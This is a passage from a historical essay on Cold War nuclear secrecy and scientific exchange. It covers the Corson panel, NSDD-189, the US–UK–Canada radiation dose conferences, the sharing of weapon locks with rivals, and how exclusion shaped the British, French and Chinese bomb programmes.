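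The six members also found that American participants had supplied significant intelligence on Soviet military technology. This supports the claim that a country knows less about a rival when it stops scientific exchange, though the National Academy of Sciences gives no examples of what the participants learned.

### Security by accomplishment

The panel recommended "security by accomplishment" over "security by secrecy". It argued that a country that publishes its research will help its rivals, but will also find errors sooner, attract better researchers and avoid repeating work. If its industry turns discoveries into products faster than its rivals, it will stay ahead even though they read the same papers. The panel's main example was the transistor. The United States shared information about it freely in the early 1950s and went on to lead the world in electronics.

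This answers Groves's warning that a secretive rival would pull ahead of an open country. The panel thought Soviet secrecy slowed the Soviet Union too, since new findings might not pass easily from its researchers to its weapon designers. The argument depends on the more open country being better at using what it learns, so it would be less reassuring against a rival with strong industry and good links between its laboratories and factories.

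The panel did not want everything open. Like Groves, it cared most about protecting practical know-how, so it worried less about a visitor who glanced at some equipment than about one who joined a research team for a year. It recommended no restriction on university research unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing fast, with little time between basic science and application.
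- It had direct military uses, or had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel thought parts of microelectronics might qualify. If such work still did not warrant classification, the government could bar citizens of named countries from joining projects it paid for. It could also ask for 60 days to comment on a paper, but could not order changes.

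### The 1985 directive and its standing

In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which turned much of this advice into policy. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from industrial development and proprietary research. Under the directive, the government was to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify the work where national security required control. If federally funded fundamental research was not classified, the government could limit how it was conducted or reported only as laws passed by Congress provided.

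The directive outlasted the Cold War. Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, and the Pentagon restated the policy to its staff in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* also describes classification as the way the federal government limits the spread of fundamental research.

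Newer restrictions mostly control who may take part and who gets money. The directive allows this through its exception for laws passed by Congress. The AAU, an association of research universities, lists a 2025 defence law that denies Pentagon funds to universities doing fundamental research with foreign institutions on a government list. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, barred fundamental research awards to companies it identifies as Chinese military companies and ordered more automated vetting. In August, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that potential adversaries were trying to steal American intellectual property, data and emerging technologies.

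Some members of Congress wanted to deny federal research money to scientists who worked with certain foreign institutions. The APLU's *Washington Update* (2026) reports that public universities helped to keep this measure, the SAFE Research Act, out of the 2026 defence law.

An American scientist can therefore still publish fundamental research for anyone to read, but may lose funding for doing that research with a listed Chinese university. The Corson panel also thought joint work carried more risk than publication. But it judged the risk by the subject of the research, while the newer funding rules depend largely on who the partner is.

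### Whether lost contact made anything less safe

There are few documented cases in which losing contact kept scientists from learning a safety lesson. The harms that scientists listed in the 1950s were missed conferences, unfilled professorships and lost goodwill. The main losses from the 1980 suspension were workshops and influence, and joint work on earthquakes continued. The Corson panel said restrictions could cause harm by narrowing criticism and delaying the discovery of errors, but it did not name an accident caused this way. The best candidate for such an accident is the October 1957 fire at Britain's Windscale reactor, which relates to the McMahon Act rather than to limits on travel.

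Less than two weeks before that fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium works near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The tank's cooling system had failed, so the liquid evaporated and the dry salts left behind heated up until they exploded. Fallout spread over roughly 20,000 square kilometres, and over the next two years the authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the area.

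The Soviet government did not admit the Kyshtym accident until 1989. Engineers elsewhere could have used the information, since the United States also stored waste from plutonium production in tanks at Hanford. But Kyshtym is a case of secrecy rather than a cut-off, because the two countries had never exchanged information about their plutonium plants. The Soviet government also hid the accident from its own people, and kept hiding it as contact with the West grew. It signed the exchange agreement with the United States four months after the explosion and sent scientists to a second Geneva conference on atomic energy in 1958.

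American secrecy also played a part, as the Central Intelligence Agency had reports of an accident within a few years and did not publish them. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in London, gave the first detailed public account in 1976. Medvedev and researchers at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, then worked out much of what had happened from papers Soviet biologists had published on contaminated lakes and wildlife. The papers described how radioactive material moved through water, soil and animals, but not why the tank had exploded.

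## The case for a safety exception

A government can refuse to tell another country how its bombs work and still tell it how much plutonium a worker's body can safely hold, or how to lock a bomb so that a thief cannot set it off. A safety exception allows this kind of exchange while barring the rest. Supporters accept Groves's view that designs and production methods deserve protection, but they think safety knowledge can often be separated from them. They also think that sharing it benefits the country that gives the help, because fallout crosses borders and an unauthorised explosion anywhere could start a war.

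The dispute between Strauss and his fellow commissioners showed how hard it can be to draw that line. The best evidence on whether it can be done comes from the exchange on radiation limits among the United States, Britain and Canada after 1948, and from a series of American decisions about whether to help foreign governments secure weapons they already had.

### A bargain over uranium

The United States reopened the exchange mainly to get uranium, not to improve safety. Arneson lists five American aims for the talks that led to the modus vivendi, of which four concerned uranium and one was to tidy up the wartime agreements. Britain held a stockpile of about 3,200 tons, and Lovett told the Joint Committee that the British negotiators had arrived under Cabinet instructions not to ship any of it. They went home midway through the talks to consult and came back ready to concede. The United States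 obtained all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for the next two years, and Britain agreed to reduce its stock to little more than its own programme needed. Britain also gave up the wartime promise that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.

In return Britain got renewed access to American research in certain areas. Safety came up in the talks on 10 December 1947, according to the State Department minutes, when Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, asked for examples of what a technical subgroup should discuss. Lilienthal suggested both "procedures for radiological safety", which protect workers, and "chemical extraction processes", which separate plutonium from spent fuel.

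The Combined Policy Committee approved the subgroup's report on 7 January 1948. It named nine areas:

- subjects that the three governments already planned to declassify
- health and safety
- research uses of isotopes
- the basic properties of the elements, including how their nuclei behave
- detection of a distant nuclear explosion
- the basic properties of reactor materials
- extraction chemistry
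- the design of natural uranium reactors "in which the power generated is not wasted"
- research experience with low-power reactors

Health and safety was therefore an area of its own, but it had no special legal standing. Lovett said any exchange would be judged by how far it promoted American national security, as the McMahon Act required, and that test applied to a table of radiation doses as much as to a reactor design. The wording on reactors also mattered for safety because, on its face, it left out reactors built only to make plutonium, which threw their heat away. Britain was building such reactors.

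### What the three countries exchanged

Some of the early information went from Britain to the United States. In May and June 1948, three American reactor specialists, led by Walter Zinn, toured British sites under the part of the agreement covering reactors. The Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948) record that Lilienthal was pleased with how much the British had shown them. Work on detecting distant explosions had not yet started.

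On their return the visitors reported that Britain had a plutonium production programme under way, which they thought was aimed at weapons. The American members of the committee met on 6 July to consider this. The Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948) records that they agreed to continue the existing exchange without proposing new areas, but would seriously consider a formal British request for one. In August Lilienthal told the public that the three countries were still sharing some technical information. The Northern Advocate's *Britain, Canada, U.S. Share Atomic Secrets* (1948) carried a report that the consultations did not include weapons.

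The clearest results came from health and safety. Specialists from the three countries met at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1949, at Harwell in 1950 and at Harriman, New York, in the spring of 1953. They met to agree on permissible doses, the most radiation the rules should allow a person to receive. Shields Warren, who ran the Commission's biology and medicine division, chaired the first conference. It set limits for radium, plutonium, thorium, polonium and strontium in the body, and produced a formula tying the amount of radioactive material a site could release to the number of people living nearby.

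The conferences used American research that had not yet been published. According to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, a US Army medical text, an American committee finished a report on new dose limits in 1949 but did not publish it until 1954. In the meantime, the report served as a basis for discussion with the British and Canadians, and then for the international commission that recommends limits worldwide.

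The channel also survived two crises that damaged the rest of the exchange. The Chalk River conference took place 13 months after Pike tracked down Cyril Smith in England. The Harwell conference followed the arrest of Fuchs, who had headed theoretical physics there. The talks on a full partnership had collapsed by then, but specialists still met and agreed on limits. By January 1951 the Commission was passing the Harwell figures to the new American civil defence agency.

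### Plutonium, iodine and radon at Harriman

The best account of how the specialists argued comes from the 1953 conference. Western (1953) wrote *Notes on Tripartite Conference* from memory for a colleague at the Commission and warned that some of it might be unreliable. He describes exchange in both directions.

The Americans presented measurements from 15 people injected with plutonium. Doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor had injected hospital patients, almost all without informed consent, to learn how the body gets rid of the metal. The results were very consistent. People passed about 0.8 per cent of the dose in their urine on the first day, 0.003 per cent a day after nine months, and 0.001 per cent a day after three and a half years. A laboratory needs these figures to estimate from a worker's urine how much plutonium is still in the body. The British described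 a case in which someone might have swallowed as much as 50 milligrams.

The specialists also discussed radioactive iodine, which reactors produce and the thyroid gland collects. John Healy, from Hanford, presented data on its possible effects on sheep, and a British delegate named Marley worried about animals grazing near British plants. Warren thought both Hanford and the British were far too cautious. But Healy and Marley agreed that the air limits needed to protect against iodine settling on grass were more than 1,000 times stricter than those needed to protect against breathing it. Four years later, iodine from the Windscale fire reached people through the milk of cows that had grazed on contaminated grass.

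Some of the agreed changes loosened limits. Alpha particles, which plutonium and radium emit, do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy, so the limits multiply their dose by a safety factor. Eisenbud (1953), in *Prospective Changes in Maximum Permissible Concentrations*, told his staff that the conference had cut this factor from 20 to 10. That alone would double the amount of alpha-emitting dust allowed in a workplace. Western recalled that nearly everyone thought the true figure was below five, and that two or three delegates had held out for the more cautious ten.

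The specialists also raised the limit for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from uranium ore, by a factor of ten, as Western remembered it. He noted that this would be a boon to the Commission in dealing with uranium mines. American uranium miners later died of lung cancer at high rates, though many had breathed air well above any of the limits under discussion. The conference tightened other limits. It halved the one for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in water vapour because new work showed that the body absorbs as much through the skin as through the lungs.

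The British tended to be more cautious. They wanted rules on averaging doses over time that would give workers a recovery period. They strongly opposed an American proposal to ignore an accidental overdose when setting a worker's later limits. The delegates did not resolve either dispute.

In these records, specialists from three countries shared and debated medical data for years with no sign that weapon designs leaked through the exchange. The records do not establish that this spared any particular worker from injury.

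### Where the channel stopped

The exception covered people who worked with radiation, and the officials who ran it were reluctant to go further. In 1952 the British submitted questions about the biological effects of atomic weapons, and later proposed many of them for a conference at Brookhaven, an American laboratory. An official at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission wrote that the chance of discussing many of the questions usefully on a classified basis was "quite remote". He thought some belonged to the military. Information about what a bomb does to people can be used both to treat casualties and to plan an attack.

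The exception did not cover the safety of the weapons either. When the two countries resumed sharing weapons information in 1958, American officials noted that British designers had done little work on making their bombs one-point safe.

Supporters of the exchange within the Commission could defend it by pointing to what the United States gained. *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program* lists a British process for dissolving spent reactor fuel without giving off fumes, a Canadian design for flat fuel elements that might more than double the output of a new plutonium plant, and British help with American intelligence on foreign atomic programmes. It also warns that refusing to share reactor technology would lead other countries to develop it themselves or turn to Britain and France for help. Like the rest of the exchange, the health and safety work was vulnerable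 because it depended on the Americans continuing to see an advantage in it.

### Why the United States shared locks with some rivals and withheld them from others

Sharing the equipment that secures a weapon is harder than sharing a dose limit, because the equipment goes inside the weapon or close to it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases to find out why the United States had helped some nuclear powers to guard against accidents and unauthorised use but not others. People who want rivals to cooperate on AI safety now cite the same history.

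| Country | Period | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | The simple idea of a PAL | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Methods of securing warheads | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security techniques | Shared |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Methods of securing warheads | Withheld |

Ding argues that whether the United States shared safety technology with another country depended on how complex the technology was and how well the two countries' engineers already knew each other. Rivalry alone cannot explain the decisions. American officials told the Soviet Union about permissive action links (PALs) when it was their country's main enemy, but the United States did not give them to Pakistan, an important partner after September 2001.

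An early PAL kept a weapon's arming circuit open until someone entered the code. One official can explain that to another in a few minutes, and competent engineers can then design their own lock without seeing the original. The country sharing the idea reveals almost nothing about its own warheads, and the recipient does not have to install a foreign device.

Engineers may build more advanced protection deep into the warhead, so that a thief cannot bypass it, or design it to disable the weapon after several wrong codes. To fit such a device, they need to know how the rest of the weapon works. Much of what they know about making it reliable is tacit. The helper must therefore work closely with the recipient's engineers and judge at each step what it can say without giving away a design. The recipient must reveal something about its own weapons and trust that the help is honest.

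Ding attributes both the know-how and the trust to regular contact. Engineers who have met for years know which subjects are safe to discuss, whom to ask and how far to believe the answer. Without that contact, two governments may agree that help is a good idea but be unable to arrange it.

### The Soviet, Russian and Pakistani cases

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent unauthorized use, to American nuclear weapons in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions, since a Soviet commander acting alone was as dangerous to the United States as an American one. They conveyed the general idea in informal conversations and in public. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed PALs in a December 1962 speech on arms control at the University of Michigan. The Soviet leadership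 already kept tight control of its warheads, so the American idea's effect on Soviet practice is hard to establish. The case is good evidence that a country can tell a rival about a simple safety method while giving up almost nothing, but weaker evidence that doing so made the world safer.

Russia's case fits Ding's theory best because the engineers were in contact before their governments reached a formal agreement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that warheads or nuclear material might go missing. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories, including Hecker, visited each other's sites, which had been closed to foreigners. The laboratories then began joint projects, so the specialists already knew each other when the two governments signed an agreement in December 1994 that let them exchange technical information on warhead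 safety and security.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Its weapons engineers had no comparable relationship with American ones, and the United States had imposed sanctions on the country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. They debated whether to offer PALs but decided against it. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent almost $100 million on help that did not involve the warheads themselves, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistani officials later said they had fitted their own code locks.

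### Safety talks with France

The United States can start cooperating on safety with a country it has refused to help for years, as it did with France. American governments in the 1960s opposed the French nuclear force, but President Nixon took a different view. In March 1971 he authorised cooperation with France on the safety of nuclear weapons, along with limited help with missiles.

But Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, reported in 1989 that the help had grown beyond safety to include warhead design. French scientists would describe what they were trying, and Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track, which Ullman called "negative guidance". This saved the French time, and the Americans could still say that they had not handed over a design.

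Supporters of an exception can fairly answer that Nixon wanted a stronger French force and would probably have helped France with or without safety talks. But the regular meetings between engineers that make complex safety help possible also give the two governments an easy way to share more if political leaders decide to.

### Objections to helping

The legal and political objection is that such help rewards a country for building the bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the recognised nuclear powers promise not to help any other state manufacture nuclear weapons, and Pakistan is not a recognised power because it had not tested a weapon before 1967. Supporters reply that a lock does not help anyone make a bomb, and that Pakistan had already built its weapons, so withholding the locks did not take them away. This argument is convincing for Pakistan but weaker for a government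 that has not yet decided whether to build weapons and might expect help once it builds them.

Another worry is that better locks might encourage riskier behaviour. A country that keeps its warheads apart from its missiles has a crude but strong protection against theft and accident. With reliable locks, its generals may feel able to assemble the weapons and send them to field units. The American record gives this some support, since one-point safety made it easier to keep complete bombs ready for use. However, the move to sealed weapons came first and created the need for that safety work. Refusing locks to Pakistan also did not keep its posture cautious, and in 2011 it tested a short-range nuclear missile intended for the battlefield.

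Recipients may also refuse a lock from a rival because they fear it contains a hidden weakness, or a switch that would disable their whole arsenal in a war. Pakistani officials had this fear. One solution is to share the principle and let the recipient build the device, as happened with the Soviet Union. That works for a simple lock, but for a complex one the recipient's engineers would need to take part in the work and test it themselves, which requires the kind of contact that Pakistan did not have.

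The strongest objection to Ding's theory is that it rests on only four cases, which differ in more than the amount of contact. In 1994 Russia was poor, newly open and receiving American money to secure its arsenal. Pakistan was under sanctions, and American lawyers doubted that the treaty allowed the help. Good political relations may produce both contact between engineers and a willingness to share, in which case the contact would matter less than it seems. The order of events in Russia supports Ding's theory, because the two countries' laboratories were working together before their governments signed an agreement on warheads. A case in which engineers met regularly and the United States still refused to share would help separate the two explanations. China comes closest, because American and Chinese weapons scientists met for part of the 1990s.

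### The cost of closing every channel

If Ding is right, a government cannot end all contact with a rival's engineers and then expect to offer safety help in an emergency. American officials faced this problem after September 2001, when they had a strong new reason to help Pakistan secure its weapons but would have needed years to build the working relationships that the most useful help required. Ending contact would do much less harm to the sharing of simple ideas, which an official can still explain in a speech.

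Sharing complex safety methods later only partly makes up for withholding them now. A government can restore permission in a day, as happened with France, but specialists cannot rebuild their working relationships that quickly. The dose conferences preserved some of these relationships between American and British specialists during the worst years of their governments' atomic relations.

Unofficial meetings can serve part of the same purpose. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has derailed official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a two-day meeting where experts exchanged views on emerging security risks, at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier. Such meetings can keep people in touch, but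 they involve far less cooperation than the joint work on warheads that American and Russian engineers did in the 1990s.

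## Did cut-offs speed up independent weapons programmes?

A cut-off can affect an excluded country in several ways, so the British, French and Chinese bombs are not enough to prove critics' claim that exclusion backfires. The country's government may decide to build a bomb that it would otherwise have done without. The work may go faster or slower, and it may cost more because engineers have to repeat what their former partner has already done. The country may also want a larger arsenal or a hydrogen bomb because it no longer trusts anyone else to protect it. A government that was going to build a bomb anyway may lose time and money to a cut-off and still end up wanting more weapons.

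### Britain's decision to start

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 August 1945 | Attlee sets up a secret committee of ministers on atomic weapons |
| 18 December 1945 | The committee approves a reactor to make plutonium |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act |
| October 1946 | Ministers approve a plant to enrich uranium |
| 8 January 1947 | A smaller group of ministers decides to build a bomb |
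| October 1950 | The first plutonium reactor starts at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast |
| 3 October 1952 | Britain tests an atomic bomb off the coast of Australia |
| July 1954 | The Cabinet approves a hydrogen bomb |
| 8 November 1957 | Britain tests a successful hydrogen bomb in the Pacific |
| 3 July 1958 | The United States and Britain sign an agreement restoring exchange on weapons |

British ministers approved the first reactor more than seven months before the McMahon Act and a month after Truman signed a promise of full cooperation. They gave it "the highest urgency and importance". Officials expected the reactor and its chemical plant to produce enough plutonium for 15 bombs a year, at a cost of about £20 million. In July 1946, ten days before Truman signed the Act, the Cabinet's defence committee accepted the armed forces' advice that Britain should have atomic weapons.

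The British plan also contributed to the American refusal. Arneson lists Britain's decision to start its own production programme first among the things that unsettled the atomic relationship after the war.

The formal decision to make a bomb came five months after the Act, so the Act could have been the deciding factor. Attlee explained the decision in his memoirs by saying that the United States might have withdrawn into isolation and that NATO did not yet exist. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the decision had "emerged" from general assumptions, above all that a great power must have every major new weapon. Attlee feared losing American protection rather than American data, but a law that treated Britain like any other foreign country must have strengthened that fear.

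The cut-off may have had more effect on the uranium plant. In October 1946 ministers were about to reject it as too expensive, at £30 million to £40 million. Michael Perrin, an official who was there, recalled that Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, arrived late and said, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs." Bevin had just spoken with the American Secretary of State and did not want any successor to be spoken to as he had been. This is good evidence that American treatment of Britain made ministers willing to spend more. However, Perrin told the story long afterwards, and in his version Bevin complained about American manners and did not mention the Act. The plant began producing highly enriched uranium only in 1954, so it did not bring the first bomb any closer.

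### What British scientists already knew

Wartime work in America strongly influenced the British programme. The scientists who had stayed in Britain wanted to use uranium-235, while those who had worked in the United States argued for plutonium, which was a more efficient explosive. Britain chose plutonium, largely because a reactor cost less than a uranium enrichment plant. British scientists lacked expertise in reactor design and did not know enough about plutonium chemistry and metallurgy. But some had worked at the wartime laboratory in Montreal, which had designed pilot reactors and done some work on extracting plutonium, and they brought that experience home.

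William Penney, who led the work on the bomb itself, had joined Los Alamos in 1944. At Groves's request he spent much of 1946 helping with the American atomic tests at Bikini Atoll, and he was still in the United States when Truman signed the Act. He returned in October and by 1 November had written a plan for a British weapons section, covering its staff and buildings. A physicist with no experience of the American project could hardly have done that in a few weeks.

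By September 1949, according to minutes published by the Department of State, the British members of a tripartite group were telling the Americans that Britain had the resources and information to make and test atomic weapons on its own. They had a reason to sound confident, because they were bargaining for a better exchange, but Britain's successful test three years later showed that they were right.

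The cut-off still hindered the British programme. British scientists remaining in the United States lost access to papers they had written only days earlier. In Britain, engineers had to work out production methods that Americans already used. The first reactor began operating nearly five years after ministers had approved it, and Penney's team could not test a plutonium bomb until the reactors had produced enough plutonium. American plant designs would probably have shortened that wait, but it is hard to say by how much because Britain was also short of coal, skilled labour and foreign currency.

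Even so, Britain tested its bomb five years and nine months after the January 1947 decision, within the five to seven years Groves had estimated for a country with a great deal of foreign help. This suggests that Britain's wartime experience did more to speed up its work than the information the Act later withheld would have done. Nothing in the sequence of events suggests that the cut-off made the work faster.

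### The American offers of 1949

The strongest evidence that continued cooperation might have limited the British programme comes from American attempts to persuade Britain to give it up. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison, 1992) reports on a British military record of February 1949 in which General Sir William Morgan, head of the British Army Staff in Washington, told the Chiefs of Staff about a conversation with Eisenhower, then acting as chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Eisenhower had "quite clearly proposed" that Britain might give up its atomic programme in return for a number of bombs. Morgan thought American officers were exaggerating the danger that a Soviet invasion would put British secrets in Soviet hands.

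Britain refused the offer. It is unclear from the record whether the Cabinet considered it, or who would have held the bombs. The historian Nicholas Wheeler thought the offer implied weapons for British aircraft and British targets, which surprised him because Washington had previously hoped that Britain would settle for bombs under American control. Another historian, John Simpson, doubted that the offer could have been carried out, since the McMahon Act stood in the way and Congress would have had to agree.

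American officials tried again in December with a more detailed plan. Arneson (1949), in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*, sent the British the remarks that Carroll Wilson, the Atomic Energy Commission's general manager, had made on 2 December. Wilson objected that Britain wanted to have on its own soil nearly everything needed to turn ore into weapons. He thought its leading scientists would do more good inside the American programme, where their ideas could quickly improve a large stockpile. Building separate facilities, he argued, would occupy most of their attention for several years and do little to improve weapons. He admitted that his plan would curtail the British effort, though Britain could still make some components.

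By Wilson's account, independence also meant that a small group in Britain had to repeat work that a larger organisation had already done in America. But he had an interest in saying so, and a British minister could reply that the repeated work would give Britain a bomb that no American president could withhold.

Newspapers soon made the talks sound closer to success than they were. On 14 December the Wanganui Chronicle's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949) carried a United Press report that Britain and Canada were willing to give up any idea of making their own bombs. The same day, a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons only that the talks had resumed on 28 November and had not finished (Hansard, 1949). In its reply two weeks later, Britain kept the right to develop weapons.

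That reply also accepted a limit of two plutonium reactors, so a partnership might well have produced a smaller British programme that depended more on the United States. A partnership is much less likely to have prevented a programme altogether. By 1949 Britain had spent two years on the bomb and was building its reactors, and the government turned down Eisenhower's simpler bargain. Nobody made an offer on those terms in 1946, before ministers had committed money and pride to a bomb.

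### The hydrogen bomb and the return of exchange

Britain's first atomic test, in October 1952, did not restore the partnership. The United States tested a hydrogen device on 1 November, which made the British achievement look outdated. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, which releases far more energy. When the Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, the US Air Force was already preparing to replace weapons of that kind.

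The Cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954. Ministers wanted to deter the Soviet Union and to have influence in Washington, which they thought only a country with the most powerful weapons would have. The first tests, in the Pacific in May and June 1957, were much less powerful than the designers had wanted, but the November test exceeded the equivalent of a million tons of TNT.

In the weeks after Sputnik, Eisenhower had already agreed with Macmillan to ask Congress to change the law. The November test strengthened Britain's claim to be a useful partner. In the summer of 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon design information, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed their agreement on 3 July.

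The 1946 law barred help to Britain whatever it did, but under the 1958 law Britain qualified for help because it had built weapons on its own. An ally that had built nothing out of respect for American wishes would not have qualified. The condition made sense to a Congress worried about spreading weapons, since a country that already had them gained less from American data. But it also showed other allies that building a bomb was the way to get American help.

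Britain's weapons programme then became much less independent. Britain soon adopted an American design for its main hydrogen bomb, and from the 1960s it bought American missiles for its submarines. The restored exchange achieved some of what Wilson had wanted in 1949, but nine years later and after Britain had paid for its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

### France and its reasons for a bomb

| Date | Event |
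|---|---|
| October 1945 | France founds its Atomic Energy Commission |
| December 1948 | The first French reactor starts |
| July 1952 | Parliament approves a plan that includes plutonium reactors |
| May 1954 | Viet Minh forces capture the French base at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina |
| December 1954 | Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France holds a meeting on atomic weapons |
| November 1956 | Britain and France halt their attack on Egypt at Suez under American pressure |
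| April 1958 | Prime Minister Félix Gaillard orders preparations for a test in early 1960 |
| 13 February 1960 | France tests an atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara |
| August 1968 | France tests a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific |

The Quebec Agreement's rule on third parties kept France out of the exchange from the beginning, so France was never cut off as the United States cut off Britain. But several French scientists had worked in the Montreal laboratory. One of them, Bertrand Goldschmidt, had also studied plutonium chemistry in Chicago in 1942, and after the war he led the French work on extracting plutonium. France therefore began with some of the same tacit knowledge as Britain, though it had fewer experienced people and none from the bomb design groups at Los Alamos.

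Exclusion did not immediately lead France to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the physicist who first led the scientific work, was a communist who opposed making weapons. The government dismissed him in 1950. The 1952 plan called for reactors big enough to make plutonium in quantity, which allowed for a bomb without committing France to one. If American secrecy alone had been enough to make France decide to build a bomb, it should have done so in the 1940s, when the secrecy was strictest.

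The defeat at Dien Bien Phu was the first event that changed French opinion. Eisenhower had declined to send American aircraft to save the base, and many French officers concluded that the alliance would not protect French interests outside Europe. Mendès France held his meeting seven months after the defeat. Those present later disagreed about whether he had approved a bomb or only research towards one, but the Commission set up a secret weapons section within days.

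The Suez crisis had a clearer effect. Guy Mollet became prime minister in early 1956 wanting a European atomic agency limited to peaceful uses. That November the United States put financial pressure on Britain to stop the invasion of Egypt, and the Soviet government hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. By the end of the month Mollet's government had agreed to a formal programme that would lead to a test. Suez supplied the political will for a bomb, but France had already begun making the plutonium in January, when its first large reactor for the purpose started at Marcoule on the Rhône.

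Prime ministers of the French Fourth Republic seldom lasted a year, but the work continued because a small group of officials, engineers and officers stayed in place and prepared each next step. The programme was already under way when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, and he inherited Gaillard's order and a planned test date. He gave the programme a public purpose and far more money.

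Exclusion had more influence on what de Gaulle then built. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, met him in Paris on 5 July 1958, two days after signing the agreement with Britain. Dulles offered to place American weapons in France under American control. De Gaulle said France would accept them only if it controlled their use. Britain had turned down much the same offer in 1949, and France refused it less than two years before its first nuclear test.

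The refusal of help also made the French programme more expensive, because France had to build its own plant to enrich uranium for weapons. The plant, at Pierrelatte near Marcoule, was one of the costliest parts of the whole effort. It reached full production only in 1967, and the hydrogen bomb followed a year later. American or British enriched uranium would have saved a great deal of money and probably some years. The delay cannot be measured by comparing French work before and after a cut-off, because France had never had such an exchange.

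### Soviet help to China, and its end

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 1955 | China's leaders start a nuclear weapons programme |
| October 1957 | The Soviet Union promises China a model atomic bomb and technical data |
| June 1959 | A Soviet letter withholds the model and the data |
| 23 August 1960 | The last Soviet nuclear experts have left China |
| 16 October 1964 | China tests an atomic bomb |
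| 28 December 1966 | China tests the principle of a hydrogen bomb |
| 17 June 1967 | China tests a full-scale hydrogen bomb |

China decided to build nuclear weapons well before any cut-off and before any promise of help with weapons. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian records, reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first offered help only with peaceful atomic energy, but Mao meant from the outset to use it as the basis for weapons. Khrushchev widened the offer in 1957 after Mao backed him against his Soviet rivals. In June 1958 Mao told his military commission that China would make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, which he thought entirely possible with ten years of effort.

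Soviet help covered nearly the whole Chinese nuclear industry. The two governments signed six agreements on uranium mining, nuclear physics, industrial plants and weapons research. Between 1955 and 1959 the Soviet Union sent 233 experts to help design and build Chinese nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese trained in nuclear engineering. In 1958 three Soviet weapon specialists lectured in China on the physics of the bomb, the design of its explosive charge and the equipment in its casing. The Soviet government told its experts to discuss only the parts of a 1951 design that they had worked on. Many were so afraid of revealing a secret that they said little. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the Chinese programme, believed that the Soviet Union was handing over outdated equipment to keep its lead.

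The model bomb never arrived. The Soviet side first asked for a special storeroom, then found fault with its security. The model and documents sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year. Shen and Xia trace the Soviet change of mind to the summer of 1958, when China shelled the Taiwan-held island of Jinmen without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev feared that Mao might drag him into a war with the United States. In its letter of June 1959, the Soviet side instead said that the transfer might wreck test-ban talks with Washington and London. It proposed to reconsider in two years and argued that China would lose nothing by waiting, because China would need at least that long to make enough material for a bomb.

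In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told the ministry in charge that China would now do the work itself and expected to need eight years. The ministry planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the techniques in five and have bombs in stock in eight. It cut other projects to concentrate on the most urgent. China later gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the letter. According to *The Bomb is Back* (Zhao, 2026), the name was chosen to strengthen the resolve of scientists and technicians. Zhao's article reviews several books, including *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) by Hui Zhang, a nuclear physicist at Harvard.

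The Soviet experts' departure in 1960 did more immediate damage than the missing model. The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 industrial projects, and only nine were complete that September. Another nine shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Most of the experts took their blueprints home, although a few left important papers with Chinese colleagues. Engineers who had not mastered a process often had to start over.

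### Whether the split helped China

Hecker thinks the break helped China overall by putting its weapons programme on a successful path, which would have been unlikely if China had kept relying on Soviet help. But he makes this claim in a single sentence and does not explain how the break helped.

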